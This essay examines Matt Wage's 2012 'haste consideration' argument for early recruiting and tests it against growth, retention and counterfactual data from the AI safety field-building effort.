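# The haste consideration and the speed of building the AI safety field

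## Wage's 2012 argument and what it assumes

The haste consideration is the argument that time, money and other resources for improving the world are worth far more to people who have them sooner. Matt Wage made it in *The haste consideration* (2012), a short post on the blog of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He argued that if you spend the next two years persuading one equally capable person to take up the work, you have already matched everything you could do in the rest of your own career. Wage did not mention AI, but the argument matters for AI safety because that field is still small and powerful AI may arrive before slow growth has produced results.

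MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* defines effective altruism, the movement Wage wrote for, as using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how a given amount of resources can help others most, and then acting on the answer. Wage uses "effective altruists" more narrowly, to mean people who devote a large part of their lives to doing as much good as they can. 80,000 Hours began in 2011, when two people about to graduate from Oxford could find no career advice that took this aim seriously. They reasoned that helping even a couple of others into high-impact careers would multiply what they could achieve themselves. This is a form of field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and organising people so that a field grows. Direct work, by contrast, is work on the problem itself, such as research or policy.

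### The two worlds

Wage starts from the guess that most people could persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to become an effective altruist in under two years, if they put all their effort into it and were strategic. He offers no data for this.

He then compares two worlds. In world 1, you do nothing altruistic for two years, then spend the rest of your life doing as much good as you can. In world 2, you spend the two years recruiting one person, then never do anything altruistic again. Wage stipulates that this person would otherwise have done nothing altruistic and now does at least as much good as you do in world 1. So world 2 is at least as good as world 1.

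The name 80,000 Hours comes from a rough estimate of a career's length, 40 years at 50 weeks a year and 40 hours a week. In world 1, you contribute 38 years of good work. In world 2, someone else contributes those 38 years, and you contribute two years of effort.

Many readers objected that world 1 could still be better, because in your 38 years you might recruit ten people as good as yourself. Wage answers that the recruit in world 2 is by definition at least as good as you at improving the world, so if you would have recruited ten people, the recruit will do something at least as valuable.

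The reply works, but only if "as good as you" covers everything you would have gone on to do, including your talent for recruiting. If you could bring in ten others, your equal is rare, and two years may not be enough to find one. The objection therefore casts doubt on the two-year guess but doesn't affect the comparison between the worlds.

### Two claims, one of them much stronger

Wage draws two lessons, and either could be true without the other. The recruiting claim is that persuading others to do good can do more good than helping directly. He suggests asking of any altruistic activity whether it improves the world more than recruiting would. The timing claim is that the same effort is worth more now than later. If you spend the next two years on recruiting, or on something equally good, those years will plausibly be worth more than the rest of your life.

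Wage concludes from the timing claim that people choosing a career should look hard at what each option would have them do in the next few years. A path that begins with several years of study and no altruistic work has a major disadvantage.

The timing claim follows from the premises. If L is the good you would do after the first two years, then recruiting during those two years produces at least L, through the recruit. Any later two years account for only part of L, so the first two are worth more than any later two as long as the remaining years are also worth something. This holds even if you would have spent years three and four recruiting as well, because L already includes whatever they would have achieved.

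Wage's argument is sound for time spent on recruiting. His headline is about "resources", but the only resource in his two worlds is two years of a person's effort. Extending the argument to money or hours of research requires a further premise, that someone can now turn the resource into more people or more money working for the same ends.

Money sometimes meets that condition. In *Giving now currently seems to beat giving later*, Peter Hurford cited the haste consideration and imagined a donor who earns $50,000 a year and gives away a tenth of it. He assumed that $10,000 of outreach produces one lifelong member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. If the donor invests the $5,000 a year at 5% for 70 years, the fund grows to about $3.2 million, enough to recruit 320 members. If the donor spends the money on outreach each year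 instead, they recruit one member every two years, each new member does the same, and the group keeps doubling. Hurford calculated that this would produce 17.1 billion recruits by year 70. He called that implausible because it exceeds the world's population, but he still thought that growth through recruiting was probably well above 5% a year.

Most good deeds do not compound in this way. MacAskill, writing about donations in general rather than about Wage's post, discusses studies that put the annual return on cash transfers to poor households at 30% to 39%. He argues that this does not make a gift worth a third more if it is made a year earlier, because the households hold the proceeds and are very unlikely to reinvest them in whatever does the most good. The benefits spread out until they grow only as fast as the world economy, about 2.25% a year, which is less than the donor could earn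 by investing. The exception is a gift whose returns fund the same purpose, as when a fundraising charity persuades new donors and many of them then pay for more fundraising.

Organisations must also be able to use the money when it arrives. In *Practical limits to giving now and the haste consideration*, Hurford pointed to the Against Malaria Foundation, which still held more than $4 million from the previous year that it had not yet spent on bed nets. The groups that did the recruiting wanted six or seven more staff between them, which he guessed would cost less than $200,000 in the first year. Beyond that sum, donating now would have had much the same effect as donating some months later.

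For direct work, a later hour can even be worth more than an earlier one. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, does not cite Wage but reasons similarly about efforts to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. He writes that an early hour of movement building could well yield a hundred hours of labour later, but an early hour of specific research may be worth less than a tenth of a later one, because the researcher can easily pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it. On Ord's view, "sooner is better" holds for growth, training and setting the right course, but much less for the research they are meant to support, so Wage's headline is too broad.

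### The argument as a rate of return

Wage's post has no formula and no comparison with investing. A commenter on Wage's post asked whether the point was that doing good earns a "return on investment". The algebra came from Tomasik, in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, who set it out in order to argue that it is too optimistic. If it takes N years to create another person like yourself, the annual rate of return r satisfies

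(1 + r)^N = 2.

With N = 2, r is √2 − 1, or about 41% a year. One altruist becomes two after two years, 32 after ten and 1,024 after twenty. Starting two years late halves the number of people at every later date, to 16 at the ten-year mark and 512 at the twenty-year mark.

This claim is stronger than Wage's, because his comparison works even if the recruit never recruits anybody. The 41% depends on every recruit finding another at the same speed indefinitely, and such growth eventually levels off. It is also very sensitive to the initial guess about how long one recruit takes. If it takes five years, the rate drops to 15%. If it takes ten, the rate is 7%, which MacAskill gives as the real return on shares in large American companies over the past hundred years. An altruist who needs ten years per recruit might therefore do as well to invest in an index fund and hire recruiters later.

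Taken literally, the same arithmetic leads to severe career advice. Four years at university with no altruistic work would leave a quarter as many people at every later date, so the degree would have to make its holder four times as effective to break even. Hurford added that law and medicine look worse because the training is long, that saving looks worse than giving, and that an altruist should perhaps borrow money to donate, since loans cost less than the returns of 20% or more that some people had suggested. He offered the point about loans as a possible reductio ad absurdum, and thought that skipping further education on these grounds would often be a bad idea.

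Others start from the opposite intuition. MacAskill finds it obvious that an 18-year-old who wants to do as much good as possible should go to a good university if they can, and he describes the four years as an investment. Ord lists a degree among the things to do early, because that leaves more years to use it. 80,000 Hours, which published Wage's post, later came to similar advice. Its *How to get good at something useful* warns readers against skipping investment in themselves for the sake of immediate impact, since they can get stuck in a path with little room to advance. None of this refutes Wage, who called study a drawback but did not say that it was never worthwhile. But study and recruiting both give up good now for more capacity later, and Wage counts the later gain only for recruiting.

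### Is it a pyramid scheme?

If recruiting doubles your numbers every two years, then recruiting is also the best thing for your recruits, and their recruits, to do. On the simple model, everyone should recruit until the last possible moment and only then start the work itself. Readers of the original post noticed that this resembles a pyramid scheme, and Toby Ord replied in the comments, which Tomasik reproduces.

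Ord answers that in a pyramid scheme each layer profits from the layer below, and because the population is finite, the people at the bottom lose out. Here, a group of people work together and some of them bring in others, but no private benefit passes from recruits to recruiters. He compares this to the founders of Google, who could have spent all their time writing code but did better to spend some of it hiring programmers, and then hiring people to do the hiring.

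He conceded to the critics that a movement that recruits people only to recruit more people would not grow much for long, even if it promised to begin the real work at some future date. It would attract more people if a large part of its time ("maybe half?") went to direct work. If each altruist spends only half their time recruiting, and recruits no faster per hour than before, a recruit takes four years instead of two and growth falls from 41% to 19% a year. The true loss is probably smaller, since on Ord's account the direct work helps attract people.

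Others in the movement also guessed at the right share. Hurford aimed to split his own donations evenly between direct work and what the movement calls "meta" work, which helps other people do good. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied in *Why we need more meta* that he guessed the movement as a whole should spend 10% to 20% on meta work, and that it was then spending under 5%. Todd's "meta" also included research on which causes deserve priority, so his figure for recruiting alone would be lower.

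Ord's reply does not answer one version of the worry. Ben Hoffman's *Effective altruism is self-recommending* does not discuss Wage, but it describes ventures that win trust, use it to win more money and responsibility, and never have anyone check the results. His main example is the charity evaluator GiveWell, which he says measured its own impact by website visits and the money it moved, and never tested its predictions about lives improved. A chain of recruiters could fail in the same way. 80,000 Hours evaluates its impact by tracking how many people significantly change their career plans because of its advice, and by early 2026 more than 3,000 had reported doing so. This is a sensible way to measure growth, but it cannot show whether the growth does any good, which depends on the work those people go on to do.

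### The premises

Three of the premises concern the recruit, who must be as effective as you, must be counterfactual (would not have joined without your effort), and must stay for a full career. Wage stipulates all three. Real recruits will fall short on each count, and the shortfalls multiply. If a typical recruit is half as effective as you, had an even chance of joining anyway, and stays for half the career you expected, that recruit is worth an eighth as much as the one in Wage's example.

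If a recruit is worth an eighth of you, 38 years of their work equals 4.75 years of yours, still more than twice the two years of direct work you could have done yourself. The recruiting claim therefore holds even when recruits are much less effective than you. But the timing claim fails, because the movement's effective strength then grows by 12.5% every two years, or about 6% a year, which is roughly the return a patient investor might hope for. At that rate, your next two years are nowhere near as valuable as the rest of your life.

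The argument also assumes that recruiting does not get harder as the movement grows. If it did, the doubling would stop. Finally, it assumes that somebody eventually does the direct work, because recruiting has no value on its own.

The argument also assumes that enough time remains. Wage's recruit has 38 years to make up for the two you spend recruiting. Suppose instead that the work will matter only for the next T years, and that recruits do only direct work. A perfect recruit then contributes T − 2 years of work and you lose two, so recruiting is better only if T is more than four. For the recruit worth an eighth of you, T has to be more than 18. Wage had no reason to expect such a cut-off for altruism in general, but the arrival of advanced AI could impose one.

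## What happens when growth slows

Wage's assumption that your recruit would not have joined without you is hard to maintain if only a limited number of people will ever be open to effective altruism and the movement will eventually reach them all. The person you recruit now would then have joined anyway, perhaps five years later, so your two years of recruiting gain five years of work rather than 38. Recruiting still gains more work than the two years it takes. The timing claim fails, though, because you could spend years eleven and twelve bringing someone else in five years early, which would be worth as much as recruiting in the first two years.

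The usual model of a movement with a ceiling is logistic growth, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. If N is the number of members and K is the ceiling, the movement grows at a rate of

r × (1 − N/K).

This rate is close to r while the movement is tiny, half of r when half of the people who might join have joined, and zero when all of them have.

### What a head start is worth

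Tomasik uses a series of this kind to explain why he thinks the 41% rate is misleading. His example is about wealth, but he applies the same reasoning to movements. Wealth in each period is as follows: 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36, 46, and then 50 in each of the fifteen periods that remain until the end of the universe, for a total of 884. Starting one period earlier would make the series begin at 2 and add one more 50 at the end. The total would then be 933, a gain of 5.5%. Someone who lived through only the first five periods would have seen growth of almost 100% a period and might have expected a head start to double everything.

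The gain is 49, the final value minus the first. Every number in between appears in both totals and cancels out, so the steepness of the early growth doesn't affect the gain. If the plateau lasted a hundred periods instead of fifteen, the gain would still be 49, but that would be less than 1% of the total. If the series stopped after five periods, the head start would raise the total by 82%, from 28 to 51. A head start is very valuable only if the counting stops while the curve is still steep, which is why Tomasik makes an exception for advanced AI arriving before growth levels off.

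Tomasik also applies the argument to the past. If an activist movement in the 1970s was growing by 50% a year, the haste consideration implies that a year of work for it in 1975 was worth about 58 years of work in 1985 (1.5¹⁰) and about 190,000 in 2005 (1.5³⁰). Tomasik finds this unbelievable. He allows for rare exceptions such as the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to found the modern animal-rights movement, but he presumes that the movement would have emerged without Singer, perhaps slightly smaller or a few years later.

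This is an appeal to intuition, and a defender of haste could accept the figure. If ten people started a movement that grew by 50% a year, it would have almost two million members after thirty years, or about 190,000 for each founder. But it is a mistake to credit the founders with all of those members, because many would have joined the cause through somebody else.

Tomasik thinks that even a logistic curve is too optimistic, because it never declines. Most past social movements are now extinct. Some won, as the campaign against slavery did in developed countries, and others lost their influence, as the opponents of interracial marriage did in the United States. Occupy Wall Street drew attention only briefly. If a movement eventually shrinks to nothing, starting it earlier brings both the peak and the decline forward, so the total in his series stays the same. He still thinks it is probably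 better for a movement to start sooner, because movements have lasting effects, but he doubts that a few years make a huge difference.

All of this assumes that the movement will exist whatever you do. Tomasik raises this problem himself, with the example of concern for wild animal suffering. Without early activists, society might never take up that concern and might instead spread wildlife through the universe, so their work could decide between two futures that last for billions of years. He concludes that somebody must do the work, but that doing it next year may not be much worse than doing it today. Whether it is much worse depends on how fragile the movement is. In his series, a delay of one period loses 49 out of 933. If the delay also carried a 5% chance of the movement never starting, the expected loss would roughly double, and a 5% chance doesn't seem far-fetched for a group of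 a dozen people.

A single cause can also be more urgent than altruism in general. Tomasik quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, who would very likely have taken $10 million immediately over $20 million in five years. That implies a discount of about 15% a year. Soares's reasons, which Tomasik finds sensible, are that early money may attract later money and would give MIRI more influence over AI safety before the field became well funded. But Tomasik denies that altruists in general should discount the future so steeply, because as old opportunities fill up, new ones appear in other causes where an altruist can still be early.

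### Early warnings and Carey's retrospective

Some of Wage's first readers had already questioned the growth he assumed. In a comment that Tomasik reprints, Zander Redwood called it "ultra-optimistic" and expected diminishing returns to set in quickly. He argued that the existing members of 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, many of them at Oxford, Cambridge or the Ivy League, were about the most enthusiastic people the movement would ever find, and that the recruits of the next couple of years would be the easiest to get.

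In the same thread, Ord separated the claim about recruiting from the claim about timing. He thought it "pretty solid and uncontroversial" that building a movement could easily be the most important work at its start. He wrote that the case for haste depended on how the rate of joining drops off and whether growth follows an S-curve. If only four people are interested, you might be able to convince all four either early on or later. Easy recruits are therefore a reason to recruit, but not to hurry unless they will be gone in a few years.

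Nine years after Wage's post, Ryan Carey, who had recruited for the movement since university, reviewed the argument in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*. By then, Carey wrote, no one in effective altruism seemed to believe it. The movement had grown by more than 50% a year around 2010, but only by about 10% a year from 2018 to 2020. A movement growing 50% a year doubles in 1.7 years, faster than Wage's guess of two years per recruit, while one growing 10% a year takes more than seven years to double. If the slowdown was purely logistic, the formula above implies that the movement had reached about three quarters of its ceiling. The slowdown may not have been purely logistic, since growth also slows when members leave or spend less of their time recruiting. Carey reported similar patterns in AI safety but gave no figures.

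Carey also argued that recruiting gets harder for each individual recruiter. Best friends are much easier to recruit than other friends, and friends of friends are easier than the people they know. Recruiting also gets harder after university. The people who did the most good because of Carey were mostly a couple of best friends from high school and some members of a local group for readers of the rationality forum LessWrong. Carey thought that recruiting as a student had probably achieved far more than any direct work done at the time, but that later attempts had achieved less than direct work.

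This would happen even in a movement with no ceiling, because each person has only a few close friends. It supports haste for a short burst of recruiting, followed by other work. Carey has sometimes given university students similar advice, guessing very roughly that the right amount of full-time recruiting is a month for some people and a year for others. Top students who could become distinguished academics or policymakers may do better to prepare for those careers.

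### How fast is AI safety growing?

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full time to reduce the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. The later figure comes from Stephen McAleese, who listed every AI safety organisation he could find and estimated its staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs). He had estimated 400 FTEs for 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. In September 2025 he estimated 1,100, with 600 technical and 500 non-technical. These figures are informed guesses. Hilton (2023) also estimated 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000.

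The growth rate depends heavily on which of these numbers you compare. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his figures for technical staff from 2010 to 2025 and got 21% a year, which means doubling about every 3.6 years, compared with Wage's guess of two. But McAleese's totals of 400 and 1,100, which are three years apart, imply growth of 40% a year, almost exactly the rate that Wage's guess implies. The figures from 80,000 Hours imply a little over 50% a year since 2017.

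The 21% is probably too low. McAleese gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. This inflates the early years and understates growth, and he agreed with a critic that his figure for 2015 was too high. The 40% is probably too high, because he searched more widely in 2025 than in 2022. About 290 of the 489 non-technical staff on his later list worked at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he had counted only 100 such staff in the whole field. The field's true growth rate could be above or below 30%, and the data are too weak to narrow it further.

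A straight line fitted the number of non-technical staff well, although McAleese noticed an acceleration around 2023. A straight line means the field adds about the same number of people each year, however large it gets. If recruits brought in others at a steady rate, the yearly additions would grow with the field.

Several readers thought McAleese had missed many people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected that he had counted the staff of AI safety organisations but left out the many academics who do such work elsewhere. The list also lacked several Chinese groups, and it gave the researcher's own centre 10 technical staff when it had about 18. Another reader noted that McAleese had always revised his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the current figure might be too low by 50% to 100%. McAleese also overcounted in places. A member of the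 Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work.

Later estimates suggest that the undercount is real. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) estimates that "only a few thousand" people are focused on the most important challenges from AI. That count covers more than AI safety in the narrow sense. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, also from 80,000 Hours, estimates that probably around 1,000 people work on alignment and control alone. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has nearly 1,000 former students in full-time safety roles. One course provider can hardly have taught nine tenths of the field, so either the field is much larger than 1,100 or BlueDot uses a looser definition of a safety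 role.

An undercount distorts the estimated growth rate only if the missing share changes over time. If McAleese always misses half of the field, his growth rate is still right. If he misses a larger share each year because newcomers increasingly work outside the organisations he tracks, the field is growing faster than he estimates.

Readers also disagreed about whether growth has begun to slow. One thought the 2025 figures made the growth curve look like an S-curve. McAleese replied that he had collected the data in September, so it missed organisations founded later that year. His list contains fifteen technical organisations founded in 2024 and five founded in 2025, and three missing months cannot explain a gap of that size. But very new organisations are also the easiest to overlook, and early logistic growth looks like exponential growth, so a single low year is weak evidence about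 whether growth is slowing.

There is better evidence of a bottleneck inside the organisations. In late 2025 MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Each supervisor can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so even organisations with money to spend hire almost nobody who needs close supervision. According to 80,000 Hours, the field-building groups Kairos and Constellation estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026, more than McAleese's estimate for the whole field. For now, the number of supervisors may limit growth more than the number of people willing to join, and another junior recruit may take a place that somebody else would have filled.

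However, the field can grow slowly even when each recruiter brings people in quickly, because most people in AI safety do work other than recruiting. If a tenth of the field's effort went into recruiting and the field grew by 21% a year through recruiting alone, each full-time recruiter would bring in about two people a year, four times as many as Wage supposed.

### Growth from outside

The same growth figures could also overstate the effect of recruiting, because some people join without being recruited. The best evidence of this is a July 2026 count of AI safety papers among all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model identified the safety papers from their titles and abstracts. There were 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, not yet including NeurIPS. The share jumped from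 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024, and has since grown more slowly, by about 45% in 2025 and 36% in 2026.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found nearly the same pattern at ten conferences, with safety papers rising from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025 and the same jump between 2023 and 2024. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both counts relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and on similarly narrow definitions of safety. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition and found that the share rose only from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025, although the number of papers more than tripled, from about 600 to over 2,000. Part of the steep rise in the narrow counts may therefore come from researchers who already worked on related problems and shifted their focus slightly.

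The July count also recorded which papers had ties to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2019, 5 of 9 did, compared with 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available in 2026. Papers with such ties increased thirtyfold, while papers without them increased about two hundredfold, from 4 to 804. Most of the growth came from people with no visible connection to the field's institutions. The list of organisations was incomplete, but the counters estimated that they had missed about 10% of the affiliations, which is far too few to change this result.

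Three government bodies (the European AI Office, the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart) account for 85 of the roughly 195 non-technical staff on McAleese's list who work at organisations founded after 2022.

If so many people are entering the field on their own, any given recruit might have joined anyway. Someone who persuaded a machine-learning student to take up safety in 2015 was probably changing that student's career. The same conversation in 2026 may only bring the change forward by a year, or alter which laboratory the student joins. This weakens the case for recruiting now, but it suggests Wage was partly right about the past, when news coverage did much less to bring people into the field.

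But the newcomers may not do the work that a recruiter would have wanted. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva counted, 72% concern interpretability (how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers deal with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or methods for controlling a model that may be working against its developers. Conference papers are an imperfect guide, since much safety research appears only in reports and blog posts, but a recruiter who brings someone into one of these smaller areas is probably more likely to have made a difference.

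Recruiters may also have caused much of the growth from outside. A professor may take up AI safety after reading papers by people recruited years earlier, and no affiliation or acknowledgment would record their influence. 80,000 Hours credits some of the field's growth to the surge of interest in large language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. It cites a survey in which Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked several hundred people in the field how they chose their path. Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors.

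That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Something can be an important influence on people's careers even if they would have done the same work without it. The figure also depends on who was asked. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes two surveys that Coefficient Giving's staff ran in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate their own grants. They surveyed employees of AI companies and key organisations, along with promising people early in their careers. Such surveys reach people in the field's own network much more easily than the unaffiliated researchers who now write most of the papers.

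Still, recruiters can do well by Wage's standard even if very few of their recruits joined because of them. BlueDot has a team of seven and has existed since 2021, so it has used perhaps 35 years of staff time. At Wage's rate of one recruit every two years, that should have produced 17 or 18 people who would not otherwise have joined, less than 2% of the nearly 1,000 former students now in safety jobs. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, which would be equivalent to about 100 careers. But the 10% is an illustration that nobody has measured, and the calculation doesn't count the course facilitators' time or allow for students who will later leave the field.

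Headcounts and papers cannot show how many of the people who entered AI safety would have done so anyway. Training programmes could get a better estimate by tracking the applicants they narrowly rejected. If most of those applicants were working in AI safety a few years later, the programmes would mainly be choosing among people who would have entered the field without them.

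## Whether recruits are as good, and whether they stay

Someone who joins only because of you may leave after a few years or turn out less useful than you hoped. Wage stipulated that neither would happen.

Tomasik points out that people tend to become less idealistic with age and don't expect to. He cites a study led by Harvard psychologists, in which people of all ages could see how much they had changed over the past decade but underestimated how much they would change over the next. Tomasik counts this as a reason for haste, because the chance that you will stop caring reduces how much you can expect to contribute in later years.

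This is a reason to act early, but not necessarily to recruit. Direct work uses your idealistic years immediately, whereas recruiting trades them for years of work by someone else, who may also lose interest. Recruiting does offer some protection if you lose interest yourself, since the recruit may carry on. If recruits are no more likely to leave than you are, Wage's two worlds remain equal, because both lose the same share of the later work.

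The available data on staying cover only a few years. MATS, which began in late 2021, reports that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Some of the others may never have entered the field. If, pessimistically, a fifth of the remaining recruits left every three years, the average recruit would work for about 13 years instead of 38. That is still far more than the two years you spent recruiting, but only a third of the career that the timing claim assumes.

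### When the recruiter changes course

Recruits who stay can also disappoint you if you change your mind and they don't. Carey thought this had happened to effective altruism. The movement told its members that they were there to help answer a question, not to adopt a fixed ideology. Their habits and attitudes hardened anyway, and when leaders began to promote what they now saw as higher priorities, members complained that the new message didn't represent them.

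A commenter called AGB replied that changes of mind are a reason to recruit, and gave an example. In 2015, you choose between a year of direct work on cause P and a year of recruiting. You expect the recruiting to produce two years of work, at your own level of ability, that nobody would otherwise have done. By 2020, you have moved to cause Q, which you now consider ten times as valuable, and only 25% of your recruits have come with you. That leaves six months of work on Q, which is worth five years on P. Recruiting therefore did five times as much good as direct work on P would have, when you had expected it to do twice as much.

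AGB's total leaves out the recruits who stayed on P. If their work is worth nothing, recruiting breaks even when 5% of recruits move, because 5% of two years, at ten times the value, equals one year on P. If work on P is still worth what you first thought, recruiting comes out ahead even when nobody moves. Recruiting goes badly wrong in this example only if P turns out to be harmful, for instance if people you recruited to make AI safer end up making it more powerful.

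Carey conceded that stubborn recruits are not an objection to the haste consideration itself, and added a note to the post. Carey still thought the benefit was small, because in practice recruits change their views only a little, especially if they joined because of messages about one cause. Recruiting also hardens the recruiter's own ideas and takes time away from thinking. Carey concluded that recruiting was "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty".

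The point about thinking time is stronger, because AGB compares recruiting only with direct work on the wrong cause. Suppose you had spent 2015 working out what mattered most. Each year you then spent on Q instead of P would have been worth an extra nine years on P. So the year of thinking would have beaten the year of recruiting if it had brought your switch forward by about seven months, or nine if the recruits who stayed behind still count. This supports Carey's advice to students to stop recruiting after between a month and a year. Neither Carey nor AGB had data on how many recruits follow a change of cause.

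### Growing too fast

A movement can also lower the quality of its recruits by taking in too many at once. In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord favoured building the movement early but thought there might be reasons not to build it as fast as possible, since rapid growth could dilute it, change its core values or make it more likely to collapse.

One advocate of rapid growth responded to worries like these by imagining that effective altruism had sought mass appeal from the start and now had a hundred times as many members, 99% of whom misunderstood at least one of its core principles. Someone trying to fix this might run more introductory courses, the advocate argued, but would never expel the 99%. The advocate inferred that opposition to rapid growth is largely status quo bias.

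The thought experiment doesn't resolve Ord's concerns. If all of today's members understand the principles, the larger movement has the same number of people who do, and they are outnumbered 99 to one. The thought experiment also assumes that the person in charge is still one of them, whereas Ord worries that, as values change, the person in charge eventually wouldn't be.

People in the movement disagree widely about how selective it should be. In anonymous interviews that 80,000 Hours published, one person wanted every philanthropist to know what effective altruism is. Another wanted to aim for people who are in both roughly the most altruistic 10% and the top 1% of performers in their fields, which would be about one person in a thousand if the two traits were unrelated.

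### What became of the trainees

The first attempts to quantify the quality of AI safety recruits relied mostly on guesswork. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published models that measured field-building programmes in research years, adjusted for quality. It estimated that a $5,200 social event at the NeurIPS conference produced 150 such years, at about $35 each, and that a $65,000 research competition produced only 26. The $35 figure is hard to believe. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, from the same series, states that most of its assumptions came second-hand after "a short moment of thought".

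Records of what trainees went on to do are more informative. BlueDot Impact admitted 342 people to its 2022 course on AI alignment, 18 of whom already worked in AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of those admitted (36%) worked in the field more or less full time. BlueDot compared the 105 newcomers' earlier career plans with what they later did, and estimated that 20 of them would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 had already intended to enter it, and the course mainly helped them do so sooner. The 20 are 19% of the newcomers, about twice the share that 80,000 Hours supposed in its illustration. BlueDot was judging its own work, but the method is sensible.

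BlueDot Impact went on to train 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total had passed 10,000 by 2026. If nearly 1,000 former students now have full-time safety jobs, the share has fallen from 36% to about 10%. The number with such jobs would have grown about eightfold, while the number of students grew about thirtyfold. Dilution could explain the fall, and so could a shortage of jobs. The comparison is also unfair to recent students, who have had less time to find work, and it includes some students who took courses in other subjects, such as biosecurity.

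BlueDot Impact now advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. If that applied to all 10,000 graduates, it would be 2,500 people. Its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said in an October 2026 interview on BlueDot Impact's blog that only two or three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. Either "impactful roles" include many jobs outside AI safety, or the 25% describes only some of the graduates.

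MATS has better evidence on quality, because mentors rate its fellows out of ten. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 for the sixth to ninth cohorts, during which the programme grew. The share of fellows rated at least eight was 22% in the sixth cohort and 40% in the ninth. On these figures, growth did not lower the quality of fellows.

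One critic who hires people in the field disputes this, writing that the typical participant had got worse over several cohorts and that half of participants could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. A member of the MATS team rejected that claim and said that measures of technical ability had consistently risen. But he agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about skill in carrying out research, which he thought was good.

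The ratings can't settle the dispute. Mentors score fellows separately on technical skill, research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS (2026) found that a single general impression explains 60% to 70% of the variation in their scores. A brilliant programmer who has never thought much about AI risk may therefore get high marks for everything, so a stable average is weak evidence that recruits are still as likely to share your view of what matters.

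### Easier problems

Able recruits may still end up working on less important problems. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that the field steers newcomers towards problems on which progress is easy to show. Wentworth imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who join a training programme. Alice works on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, finds out why this is so hard, realises she is making no progress and moves to another area. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces modest results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth argues that after many such cases, most people in the field are working on whatever was easy.

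Wentworth adds that newcomers often notice a hard problem, see no way to approach it and turn away within seconds. He blames recruitment through effective altruism's student groups, which he says attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He would rather recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, and have them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

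Two people who later reviewed the post on LessWrong disagreed about its value. One said Wentworth was wrong about MATS fellows' technical backgrounds, and that much of what he condemned was a correct decision to work on problems people can solve. This reviewer also thought that most work in many fields is poor but a few people still do good work. The other found much of the post insightful, including its criticism of student recruiting, but believed that researchers with good judgement can do excellent work by following their curiosity, even if they don't work on the central problem directly.

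Wentworth assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong things, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. His account of the incentives is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on that assumption. A MATS mentor who wanted fellows to spend their time thinking noticed the same problem, since a project with visible results helps a fellow's career most. The concentration of safety papers in a few popular areas also fits his account, although papers would be concentrated there too if those areas were the right ones. But physicists also need funding and jobs, so the same incentives would act on them. Wentworth has only an undergraduate degree, which suggests that a recruiter who looked for doctorates would miss some of the right people.

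If the field rewards the wrong work, an equally able recruit may do less good than you would have done, only because you joined when fewer people were offering rewards.

### Too many applicants, too few people to hire

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers also summarised memos that attendees had written for the event, and reported broad agreement that AI safety lacks talent more than it lacks money. One respondent thought it much more important to recruit experienced people, who can found and lead organisations and bring in others like themselves, than to recruit more juniors. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents picked technical safety research.

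A critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly for their agreement with particular views, recommended memos by prominent people who held those views, and then presented the survey results as the beliefs of leaders in the field. An organiser replied that attendees had voted up the memos, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The answers about a shortage of talent also call for caution because people who lead organisations notice the jobs they can't fill, and the applicants they turned down were not at the summit.

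MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. In summer 2022, MATS accepted 33% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs a similar research fellowship, usually accepts about 3%.

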